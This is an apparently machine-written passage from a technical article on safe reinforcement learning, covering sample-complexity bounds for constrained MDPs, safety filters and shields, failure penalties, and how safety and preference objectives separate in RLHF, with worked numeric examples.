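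In a version of the delivery robot example, going fast has reward 1 and causes an accident of cost 1 with probability 0.01. Going slow has no reward and no accidents, and the budget is 0.01. The best policy always goes fast, and the margin is 0.01. If the agent overestimates the accident rate by 0.001, it has to go slow in one delivery out of eleven, which loses 0.09 of the reward. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 9,900 fast deliveries, whereas a standard error of 0.1 takes one.

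But relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1 would accept an accident rate of 0.11, eleven times the budget. Learning with the constraint takes as little data as learning without it only if the designer tolerates as large an error in cost as in reward. Vaswani and colleagues note that the two tolerances can differ. In this example, a designer who allows an excess of only 0.001 needs about as accurate an estimate as a designer who allows none.

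Additional constraints also raise the bounds. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, prove a relaxed bound that grows with the number of constraints, m, and a strict bound that grows with m³ and 1/ξ². Going from one constraint to five would multiply the strict bound by 125, but because this is an upper bound, fewer samples may be enough.

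The amount of data needed also depends on the margin in problems that use long-run averages instead of discounting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound for the strict case that contains the factor 1/(ε²ξ²). The margin also appears in bounds for problems where states are described by features rather than listed. For d features, Xingtu Liu's master's thesis gives an upper bound of d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for the relaxed case and d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ξ²) for the strict case. The thesis also proves a lower bound for the strict case that is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

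### Learning without a simulator

An online learner can't choose which state to sample, so it has to reach the states it knows little about. For episodes of H steps, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, obtain bounds of |S||A|H³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility. These have the same form as the simulator bounds, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). The simulator lower bound for strict feasibility also applies online, because a simulator can always be used to generate online episodes.

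Their algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it raises its reward estimates and lowers its cost estimates for rarely tried actions, which encourages the agent to try them. The best proofs for ordinary problems don't extend directly to this setting. One of them relies on the optimal policy remaining optimal at every later step, which Haviv's example showed can fail under a constraint. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by planning at fixed multipliers from a grid, so that each plan solves an ordinary Markov decision process. This saves data but not computation. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the relaxed theorem requires on the order of 10⁸ such plans in every episode.

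The returned policy is a mixture of the policies from all episodes, including the first ones, which the agent chose with almost no data. Under strict feasibility, the agent aims below the budget in later episodes to offset the early excess. The mixture therefore satisfies the constraint, even though many of the episodes may have violated it.

### Ordinary and strong violation

Let π_t be the policy that the agent follows in episode t. Over T episodes,

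ordinary violation = max( 0, Σ_t (V_c(π_t) − b) ),

strong violation = Σ_t max( 0, V_c(π_t) − b ).

Unused budget in one episode cancels excess cost in another under the first definition but not the second. Regret, the total reward lost compared with π*, has the same two versions. Strong regret counts only the episodes in which the agent earns less than π*.

If the robot with a budget of 0.4 plays "fast" in 2 rounds out of 5, its ordinary violation is zero, but its strong violation is 0.24 per round. Its strong regret is also 0.24 per round, because it loses 0.4 in each of the three slow rounds.

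A robot that goes fast with probability 0.4 in every round has no strong violation, yet in the long run it makes just as many fast deliveries. Strong violation therefore measures whether each round's policy had an acceptable expected cost, not how many accidents occurred. The distinction matters little for battery wear, but more if one round's policy serves a whole city for a day, or if harm from several bad rounds accumulates. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the examples of automated anaesthesia and thermal stress in power grids, where a few severe breaches could cause irreversible harm.

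### Posterior sampling with bounded ordinary violation

Ordinary violation can stay below a constant while regret grows only like √T. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) proves this for an agent that starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible transition models. Before each episode, the agent draws one model from its current distribution and chooses the best policy for that model at the current multiplier. It then updates the multiplier using the policy's estimated cost, runs the episode and updates the distribution by Bayes's rule. The agent explores because it sometimes draws a model in which an unfamiliar action looks good.

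To limit violations, the agent aims below the budget by a margin proportional to 1/√t in episode t. Over T episodes, these margins add up to a multiple of √T, which is enough to offset the total error from learning. The timing of the errors does not matter, because in ordinary violation, episodes under budget offset episodes over it.

The agent has to know a cost level c₀ below b that some policy can achieve in every model the prior allows. The regret is then of order

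(H^{2.5}/(b − c₀)) √(|S|²|A|T),

and the bound on the violation does not depend on T. However, the constant can be large. Early in learning the margin may exceed b − c₀, in which case the tightened problem may have no solution. This phase lasts on the order of H³|S|²|A|/(b − c₀)² episodes, and the bound allows an excess of up to H − b in each. With H = 10, 10 states, 2 actions and b − c₀ = 1, that is 200,000 episodes before constants and logarithms.

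The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior. If the agent exceeded the budget by 0.2 in half of the possible models and stayed 0.2 under it in the other half, this would count as no violation, even though the agent operates in only one of them.

### FlexDOME and strong violation

A shrinking margin alone does not control strong violation. If the robot aims for 0.39 instead of 0.4 and its policies still alternate between "always fast" and "always slow", it goes fast in 39 rounds out of 100 instead of 40. Each of those rounds still exceeds the budget by 0.6.

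FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, therefore combines a margin with the regularised primal-dual updates from the previous section, which stop the policies from oscillating. With one constraint, its analysis bounds the excess cost in episode t by

H^{3/2} √(2Φ_t) + (4H/ξ) τ_t − m_t,

where Φ_t measures the distance from the regularised solution, τ_t is the regularisation weight and m_t is the safety margin. The first term covers errors in optimisation and estimation, and the second covers the distortion from regularisation. If the margin is larger than both together, episode t has no violation at all. The margin thus has to cover the error in every late episode, and not just in total.

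Zuo and colleagues use a step size of t^{−5/6} and a regularisation weight of t^{−1/6}. The errors then shrink at least as fast as t^{−1/6}, up to logarithms, and the margin shrinks at the same rate with a large enough constant in front. Over T episodes, FlexDOME has

strong violation of order 1 and strong regret of order T^{5/6},

both up to logarithmic factors, so the violation is "near-constant" and may still grow slowly. The regret comes from aiming below the budget in every episode, since the sum of t^{−1/6} is about 1.2 T^{5/6}. For a million episodes, T^{5/6} is 100,000, while √T is only 1,000.

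According to Zuo and colleagues, earlier methods whose final policy converges had strong violation of order T^{0.93} or T^{6/7}. Other methods achieve √T for both strong regret and strong violation, but without convergence of the final policy.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a policy that satisfies every constraint by a margin ξ. The agent does not need to know this policy, but it does need to know ξ to set the cap of 4H/ξ on the multiplier. It can learn the rewards, the costs and even the budget from noisy observations.

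As with posterior sampling, the bound allows an excess of up to H per episode during a long early phase, which the constant obscures. The prescribed margin contains a problem-dependent constant C. For H = 5, even with C = 1, the margin starts above 40, although the total cost of an episode cannot exceed 5. Shrinking the margin to 0.5 would take more than 10¹¹ episodes.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. They scaled the theorem's margin down by a factor of 100,000 because it was too conservative. With noisy budgets, FlexDOME was the only one of three methods to keep the violation near zero throughout. With a fixed budget it kept this advantage but lost slightly more reward than its closest competitor. These results are good evidence for the design, but not for the theorem's margin, because the experiments used a much smaller one.

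A second theorem guarantees that, with fixed settings chosen for a target ε, the final policy has an optimality gap of order ε and no constraint violation after on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. This rate looks too fast if the agent has to learn the transition probabilities. In the paper's recursion, estimation error adds about 1/(τ√t) to Φ_t. With τ = ε and t = 1/ε⁴, this is about ε, so the error in reward and cost is about √ε, or 0.1 for ε = 0.01. Reducing that error to ε would take on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes.

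### Large problems without a transition model

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, September 2026) extends guarantees for the final policy to linear CMDPs. In these problems, the transition probabilities, expected rewards and expected costs are all linear functions of known features of the state and action. The method is model-free, meaning it estimates action values directly by regression without building a table of transition probabilities. It also compresses each policy update into a fixed number of parameters, so it does not have to store past value estimates.

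The number of episodes needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. If the parameters can represent every policy update exactly, reaching a final error of order ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes when the agent reuses all its past data, and 1/ε¹⁰ when each update uses only fresh episodes. Tran and colleagues report that the earlier analysis by Müller and colleagues implied 1/ε¹⁴ for tabular problems. The improvement comes mainly from keeping the cap on the multiplier fixed as ε shrinks, which allows a regularisation weight of order ε instead of ε².

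These bounds are still far from practical. The bound for reused data contains H¹⁶/ξ⁶, while the general lower bound is only 1/ε². An error of ε_act in each policy update also adds a term of order H^{5/3}(ε_act/ξ)^{1/3} to the final error. With H = 10, ξ = 1 and ε_act = 0.001, this term is about 4.6, nearly half of the highest possible reward.

The agent must know the features and a lower bound on the Slater margin. The theorems allow the final policy to exceed the budget by up to the final error, and they do not bound the total violation during learning. In a small synthetic test, the regularised updates oscillated much less than the unregularised ones, with both fresh and reused data.

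### What the agent must know before the first episode

Knowing the Slater margin is not enough to make the first episode safe. Suppose the delivery robot has two unlabelled buttons, one for "fast" and one for "slow". If its first policy presses the left button with probability x, the expected cost is x if that button means "fast" and 1 − x if it means "slow". One of these is at least 0.5, so no first policy is guaranteed to stay within the budget of 0.4. The margin is 0.4 in both cases, so knowing it does not help the robot choose. FlexDOME starts with every action equally likely, so its first policy would exceed the robot's budget by 0.1.

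A known safe policy solves this problem. If its cost is c₀ and no episode can cost more than H, the agent can try an untested policy with probability q and follow the safe one otherwise, as long as

q ≤ (b − c₀) / (H − c₀).

The expected cost is then within the budget from the first episode, whatever the untested policy does. With H = 10 and b = 1, the agent can explore in about one episode out of 19 if c₀ = 0.5, but only one out of 91 if c₀ = 0.9. The agent therefore needs to know the safe policy's cost, or an upper limit on it, and safe learning is slow when that cost is close to the budget.

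More refined methods use the same kind of knowledge. Kalagarla and colleagues report that DOPE, a 2022 algorithm by Bura and colleagues, avoids violations with high probability and has regret of order √T when it starts from a known safe policy. The guarantee still concerns expected costs, so single runs can exceed the budget unless something like a safety filter prevents it.

The margin is easier to estimate with a simulator. Vaswani and colleagues show that about |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ξ²) samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two. Without a simulator, the agent would have to collect those samples in the real environment, before it knows how much it can safely explore.

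## Can safety be separated from reward when violations are forbidden outright?

Yes, provided that every run starts in a safe state and a safety filter blocks exactly the actions that could lead to failure. When failure must have probability zero, the safety of an action depends only on what could happen after it, not on the rewards or the policy's behaviour in other runs. An engineer can therefore work out the safe actions first, then train for reward with an ordinary learning algorithm. An expected constraint does not generally allow this, because all runs share one budget and the best way to divide it depends on the rewards.

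### States that can be kept safe forever

Let F be the failure set, the states that the agent must never enter. For a car near a cliff, F contains every position past the edge. A car still on solid ground may be moving too fast to stop, so the agent must do more than avoid F at the next step. It must stay in the safe set Ω*, the largest set of states outside F in which every state has an action that keeps the agent in the set, whatever the random outcome.

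An action is safe in a state s of Ω* if all its possible outcomes are in Ω*:

A_safe(s) = { a : every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 is in Ω* }.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a stationary policy avoids failure with probability one from every state in Ω* if and only if it uses only safe actions. An unsafe action might take the agent out of Ω*, where every policy has a positive probability of failing.

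Suppose the car is d cells from the edge and moves v cells per step. At each step the driver can raise the speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and the car then moves at the new speed. It fails when d is below zero. Braking to a stop from speed v takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, so Ω* contains the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. At speed 3 and five cells from the edge, braking is the only safe action. Keeping speed 3 would leave two cells, but stopping from that speed takes three.

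The definition depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If the brakes had a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, a car moving at speed 1 with 1,000 cells to spare would be outside Ω*, because the brakes could fail 1,001 times in a row. Only a stationary car would be safe, and it could never start moving without becoming unsafe. Some systems have no safe states under this definition, and for those *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) suggests alternatives such as limiting the risk.

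### The safety Bellman equation

To compute Ω*, let g(s) be a safety margin that is negative exactly in F, such as the distance to the edge. Let V_safe(s) be the largest margin the agent can guarantee for the rest of the run, using the best policy against the worst possible outcomes. The smallest margin in a run occurs either now or later, so

V_safe(s) = min{ g(s), max_a min_{s′} V_safe(s′) },

where s′ ranges over the possible next states. The safe set consists of the states with V_safe(s) ≥ 0. The equation resembles the ordinary Bellman equation, but it takes a minimum over time instead of adding up rewards. Control theorists call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

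An algorithm can solve a finite problem by starting with V = g and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After k rounds, V is the best margin the agent can guarantee over the next k steps. For a car at speed 4 and five cells from the edge, V starts at 5 and then falls to 2, 0 and −1, so three rounds are enough to show that the car will go over.

The starting guess matters because the equation can have many solutions. For example, if all margins are at least −10, setting V to −10 everywhere solves it and wrongly marks every state as unsafe. An algorithm that starts from g reaches the largest solution, which is the correct one.

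Discounting gives a version with only one solution:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max_a min_{s′} V(s′) }.

This update is a contraction, because taking a minimum or maximum never increases the largest difference between two guesses. But discounting gives less weight to later failures, so it can mark doomed states as safe. For example, with γ = 0.8, the car at speed 4 has a value of about 0.81, assuming it stops and stays one cell past the edge. The discount factor therefore has to be close to 1, and Oh and colleagues use 0.995 to train their filter.

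Oh and colleagues report that exact dynamic programming does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. Larger systems need approximations, such as neural networks.

### The separation theorem

A perfect safety filter is a function φ that takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. For every s in Ω*, it must satisfy two conditions:

1. φ(s, a) is safe for every proposed action a;
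2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter φ as part of the environment. If the agent proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward r(s, φ(s, a)) and moves according to P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)). The learning algorithm does not need information about whether the filter has replaced an action.

Their theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time, that every run starts in Ω*, that the transition rule and rewards are fixed, and that rewards are bounded. It makes three claims:

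1. No run leaves Ω* during training, whatever policies the algorithm tries.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a policy is within ε of optimal from every state in the filtered environment, running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe one.

The first claim follows by induction, since each run starts in Ω* and each executed action keeps it there. The second holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed transitions and bounded rewards. Existing convergence proofs therefore apply, including those for tabular Q-learning and two-time-scale actor-critic methods, as long as their other conditions, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, also hold in the filtered environment.

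For the third claim, compare the Bellman equations for the filtered environment and for the original environment with only safe actions:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) V(s′) },

V(s) = max_{a in A_safe(s)} { r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }.

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so the two right-hand sides are equal. Both updates are contractions, so they have the same unique solution. Running a policy in the filtered environment executes the same actions as running it in the original environment and applying the filter to its actions, so the two earn the same reward and fall short of the optimum by the same amount.

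Bellman's principle therefore holds again in its original form. In a finite problem, one deterministic policy is optimal from every safe state, so the starting distribution does not affect which policy is best. Massiani and colleagues likewise describe problems with zero permitted risk as essentially unconstrained inside the safe set.

An overly cautious filter keeps the agent safe but also blocks some safe actions. The same proof then gives the best policy among those the filter allows, which may earn much less than the best safe policy, as when a filter keeps the car safe by never letting it move.

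### Why training and use need the same filter

Suppose an agent on a riverbank can choose "cross", "detour" or "wait". Crossing the ice gives a reward of 10 but could end in failure. The detour gives 6 and waiting gives 0, and both are safe. The definition of a perfect filter allows any safe action to replace an unsafe one, so the filter may turn "cross" into either "wait" or "detour".

| Filter in training | Filter in use | Learned proposal | Result |
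|---|---|---|---|
| None | "cross" becomes "wait" | cross | 0 |
| "cross" becomes "wait" | The same | detour | 6 |
| "cross" becomes "detour" | "cross" becomes "wait" | cross or detour | 0 or 6 |
| "cross" becomes "detour" | None | cross or detour | possible failure, or 6 |

In the first row, the agent learned that crossing gives a reward of 10, so it keeps proposing "cross" and the filter makes it wait every time. In the second row, the only one the theorem covers, "cross" gave a reward of 0 during training, so the agent learned to take the detour. In the last two rows, "cross" and "detour" both gave a reward of 6 in training, so the agent had no reason to prefer one over the other.

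Control researchers have seen problems like the one in the first row in practice. Oh and colleagues cite studies in which a policy that did not account for its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the constant overrides made the system oscillate. They describe their own policy as trained "agnostic" to the filter, meaning that the policy needs no information about the filter, though the filter must still be active during training.

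### Shields and earlier separation results

Parts of the separation result are older. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a similar component, called a shield, from safety rules written in temporal logic. These rules can refer to the past, so the shield's state records the relevant history. To find the safe actions, they solve a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent chooses the worst outcomes that a simplified model of the environment allows.

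One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay in that position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before it can close again. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

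A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, while a post-posed shield replaces unsafe actions the agent proposes. Alshiekh and colleagues argued that ordinary convergence results apply to both, since the shield and the environment together form a Markov decision process, provided that the agent observes the shield's state and the rule for replacing actions stays fixed. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if, under the simplified model, that action could lead to a violation the agent could not prevent.

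Oh and colleagues claim to be the first to prove that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce long-run performance. Their claim to novelty is strongest for the explicit proof that the filtered policy matches the best safe policy, including in continuous state spaces, and much weaker for the convergence result.

Alshiekh and colleagues also considered how an agent should learn when the shield replaces an unsafe action. Training can either penalize the unsafe action or assign it the reward of the action that replaced it. They note that in both cases the shield must stay active after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

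Alternatively, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. In the river example, this would help even an agent trained without a filter. If the agent ranked "cross" first, "detour" second and "wait" third, the shield would execute the detour. This method is less reliable over several steps, since the agent may rank an early action highly only because it leads to an unsafe one later.

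These choices affected performance in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the optimal path. Shielded agents that proposed one action at a time, or received punishments, settled on worse paths. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal eventually may therefore still perform suboptimally after a training run of limited length.

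*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested switching off a shield after 1,000 episodes. The agent still performed well because it had already learned where to find the reward, and it did even better when the shield was phased out gradually. But this experiment measured performance, and in the main comparison only the shielded agents avoided all violations of the safety specification.

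Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, separate safety from reward in the value function itself. A barrier B(s, a) is 0 if the agent can take action a and still avoid damage forever, and −∞ otherwise. Adding it to the ordinary action value rules out all unsafe actions. The barrier has its own Bellman equation:

B(s, a) = E[ I(damage) + max_{a′} B(s′, a′) ],

where I is −∞ if damage occurs and 0 otherwise. The equation does not contain the reward. Any positive probability of −∞ makes the whole expectation −∞, so in a finite problem this is the safety Bellman equation with only two possible values.

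### Why an expected budget does not separate

Suppose each run starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In each state the agent can take a risky action, which has a 2% chance of causing an accident, or a safe action with no reward and no risk. The overall probability of an accident must not exceed 1%. The agent can therefore always take the risky action in one of the states, but not in both.

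If the risky action yields a reward of 10 in A and 4 in B, the agent should take it in A, for an expected reward of 5. If the rewards are swapped, it should take it in B. The accident probabilities are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine in which state to block the risky action. A filter that allows it only in A would reduce the expected reward to 2 in the second case. A filter that allows it half the time in each state would give 3.5 in both cases.

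When failure is forbidden outright, any combination of safe choices in different states is safe, so a filter can check each state separately. Under a budget for expected violations, an agent can stay within the budget by taking a risky action only in state A or only in state B, yet exceed it by taking the action in both. Whether the action is acceptable in A therefore depends on what the agent does in B, and the best way to divide the budget between them depends on the rewards.

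A shield can still enforce a limit on total risk if the agent can choose how to divide that risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add a safety level to the state. This level limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. The agent divides the level among the possible next states in the same way as the promised budgets described earlier.

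In the example, the agent starts with a level of 0.01 and can assign 0.02 to A and 0 to B, or the reverse. The engineer can build the shield without knowing the rewards, but the agent needs the rewards to choose between these assignments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every stationary policy in the shielded process is safe and that the best one is close to the best safe policy of the original problem.

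The method requires known transition probabilities for the safety-relevant part of the system. It also needs an upper bound on the smallest failure probability achievable from each state, because no safety level can be lower than that minimum. Ordinary value iteration approaches these probabilities from below, so stopping it early could make a state look safer than it is. The method therefore uses variants that produce upper bounds.

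Limiting the risk of each action is simpler but does not control the total risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes the risk of every state-action pair and blocks actions according to a threshold. A test on a slippery cliff used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. If a shield allows every action with a risk of up to 0.01, an agent could take a 0.01 risk 100 times and have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

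By contrast, a budget that applies to each run separately does allow separation. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, allow at most Δ units of damage in any run and include the remaining budget k in the state. The smallest budget needed to take action a in state s is

k*(s, a) = max_{s′} { damage(s, a, s′) + min_{a′} k*(s′, a′) },

where s′ ranges over the possible next states and damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the transition could cause damage and 0 otherwise. An action is allowed if k is at least k*(s, a). The rewards don't appear in this rule, because what one run spends never limits another.

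This equation also has many solutions, since adding the same number to every k* gives another. Castellano and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from zero, leads to the correct solution.

### Penalties that enforce a hard constraint

A fixed penalty can also replace a hard constraint. For the delivery robot with a budget of zero, any penalty above 1 per unit of cost makes "slow", the correct choice, the only best action.

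Massiani and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic systems. They assume that once the agent leaves the safe set, it fails within at most T steps. Then there is a finite threshold p* such that with any failure penalty above p*, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is also an optimal safe policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, their formula gives a threshold of at most

( (1 − γ^{T+1})/(1 − γ) + 1/γ ) / γ^T.

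The first term in the numerator is the most reward that the agent could collect between leaving the safe set and failing. The second allows for a higher reward at the step when it leaves. The denominator is γ^T because the agent might not incur the penalty until T steps after leaving. With γ = 0.9, the bound is about 23 for T = 10 and about 2,100 for T = 50. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state at which the designer can tell that failure is inevitable.

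The reward function also affects how large the penalty must be. In one of their examples, a satellite has to reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. Any positive penalty is enough if the satellite is rewarded only for reaching the target, but the penalty has to be about 111 if it receives a reward of 1 for being near the target position at any speed. Some high-speed states that are certain to end in failure also earn this reward, which outweighs a small penalty.

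The guarantee does not extend to problems where some risk is allowed. Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-action example that has the same tie as the delivery robot example when the budget is 0.4.

Random outcomes can make the required penalty much larger. If an unsafe action gains an extra reward of G but causes failure with probability q, the penalty must exceed G/q, ignoring discounting. If q is one in a million, the penalty must exceed a million times the gain. A perfect filter blocks the action however small q is. It also prevents failures during training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties alone usually has to fail before it learns to avoid failure.

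### Learning what is safe

The theorem assumes that the filter already exists. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for some model of which actions are unsafe the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable. An agent that has to learn which actions are unsafe from experience will cause some damage while learning.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove a bound on this exposure in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. In their simplest setting, an agent chooses among several machines, some of them unsafe, and permanently discards any machine that causes damage. If a machine causes damage with probability μ per use, detecting it takes 1/μ uses on average. The agent therefore uses unsafe machines at most the sum of 1/μ times in expectation, where the sum is over those machines, and it never discards a safe one.

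With three unsafe machines that each cause damage 10% of the time, the agent uses them at most 30 times on average and causes damage at most three times. If each machine causes damage only 0.01% of the time, the bound rises to 30,000 uses, and the agent may treat the machines as safe for most of that time. This approach is acceptable only if the first instance of damage is tolerable, so it doesn't suit catastrophic failures. For full Markov decision processes, Castellano and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds all unsafe state-action pairs in finite expected time.

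### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a simulated car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In "Goal", the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In "Circle", it has to drive quickly around a circle without crossing the wall. They ran each method with five random seeds.

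They used two filters, both based on the same learned safety value function and a learned fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe. The value-based filter uses the value function to decide whether to override a proposed action. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and allows the action only if the car comes to a near stop without failing. A stopped car can remain stopped, so the rollout-based filter guarantees safety as long as its simulation is accurate.

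The baselines were constrained policy optimization and soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards randomness as well as performance. Soft actor-critic had no explicit constraint, but each violation ended the episode and cut off future rewards. Oh and colleagues also used soft actor-critic to train the policies used with the filters. They compared violations after 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

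| Method | Violations in Goal | Violations in Circle | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | None | Similar to the others in Goal, highest in Circle |
| Value-based filter | Fewer than both baselines | Fewer than both baselines | Similar to soft actor-critic |
| Soft actor-critic | Second most | Most | Similar to the value-based filter |
| Constrained policy optimization | Most | Second most | Low at first, similar to soft actor-critic after longer training |

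The rollout-based filter also sped up learning in Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because driving faster earns more reward but leads to more collisions with the wall, so the filter prevents a lot of unproductive exploration. The filter made less difference in Goal, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

These results support the claim that filtering need not reduce performance, but they do not directly test the optimality theorem. Neither filter is perfect, since the value-based one allowed some violations and the rollout-based one can block a safe action if its particular fallback policy would not stop the car in time. The best safe reward is unknown, so the experiments could only compare the methods with one another. In Circle, the rollout-based filter beat unfiltered soft actor-critic, which suggests that the unfiltered method had not found the best policy.

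The violation counts cover only the task policy's training. The filters' safety policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the training budget for Goal and about 13 times that for Circle. Oh and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred during this earlier stage, but there were probably some, since a model-free method had to learn where the car fails. The claim of "zero violations during training" therefore does not apply to the whole process, and the comparison of learning speed also omits these 2 million steps.

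Leaving them out is reasonable if the same filter will serve many tasks, because it needs training only once for a given system and failure set. It is also reasonable if the filter learns in a simulator and the task policy then learns on a real machine, because only the second stage can cause harm. Both stages of these experiments ran in simulation, so the experiments do not show whether a filter learned in a simulator would keep a real car safe.

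## Can a language model be trained for safety and for preferences separately?

Training for safety and training for preferences can be only partly separated. In the standard formulation, a developer can train a language model for helpfulness first and for safety second, and reach the same optimum as training for both at once. But the right weight on safety in the second stage depends on the rewards from the first, unless the developer forbids every unsafe response outright, as with the safety filters in the previous section.

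### Training from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats a language model as a policy π(y | x), the probability of giving response y to prompt x. A whole response counts as one action, so the problem is a CMDP with a single decision, like the delivery robot's. The prompts are the starting states.

Developers first train the model on good example responses, which gives a reference policy π_ref. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that annotators prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). A separate network, the reward model, learns scores that make the observed choices likely. Finally, the developers train the policy to maximise

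E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where β > 0 sets the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

For safety, they add a second score g(x, y), which is higher for safer responses, and require E[g(x, y)] to be at least g_min. This is an ordinary constraint on expected cost, with cost −g and budget −g_min.

### Why the optimum factors

Take one prompt and a fixed multiplier λ, and define

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) + λg(x, y))/β ) / Z(x),

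where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting gives, for any policy π,

E[r + λg] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_λ).

The last KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ. So π_λ is the only policy that maximises the Lagrangian, and the ties that made a fixed penalty fail for the delivery robot cannot occur. Training at the optimal multiplier λ* therefore gives the constrained optimum.

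Since exp((r + λg)/β) is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(λg/β), training can proceed in two stages. The first stage leaves out the safety term λg and produces π_r, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The second starts from π_r and produces a policy proportional to π_r exp(λg/β). Ordinary RLHF would give this same policy with g as the reward, π_r as the reference policy and β/λ as the penalty.

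Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* and note that the order of the stages doesn't matter. They also note that the result depends on this particular KL penalty, because other measures of distance do not turn a sum of scores into a product of factors.

### The multiplier still depends on the reward

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. The risky answer has r = 1 and g = 0, and the safe answer has r = 0 and g = 1. Let β = 1, and suppose the policy must give the safe answer with probability at least 0.6.

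The log-odds of the safe answer are λ − 1. A probability of 0.6 requires log-odds of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so λ must be 1.405. If training is done in two stages, the reward training first lowers the probability of the safe answer from 0.5 to 0.27, and the safety training then raises it to 0.6.

If the safety scores and the requirement stay the same but the risky answer has a reward of 2, the log-odds are λ − 2 and λ must be 2.405. A developer who kept the old value of 1.405 would get the safe answer with a probability of 0.36. If the risky answer had a reward of 0.5, the old value would give the safe answer with a probability of 0.71, which is safer than required but gives up some reward.

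A developer can therefore reuse safety data and safety scores with a new reward model, but has to find the multiplier again. This is harder when β is small. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1, the right multiplier is 1.041, and setting it 0.1 too low reduces the probability of the safe answer to 0.36.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asked for advice on becoming a serial killer, a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness.

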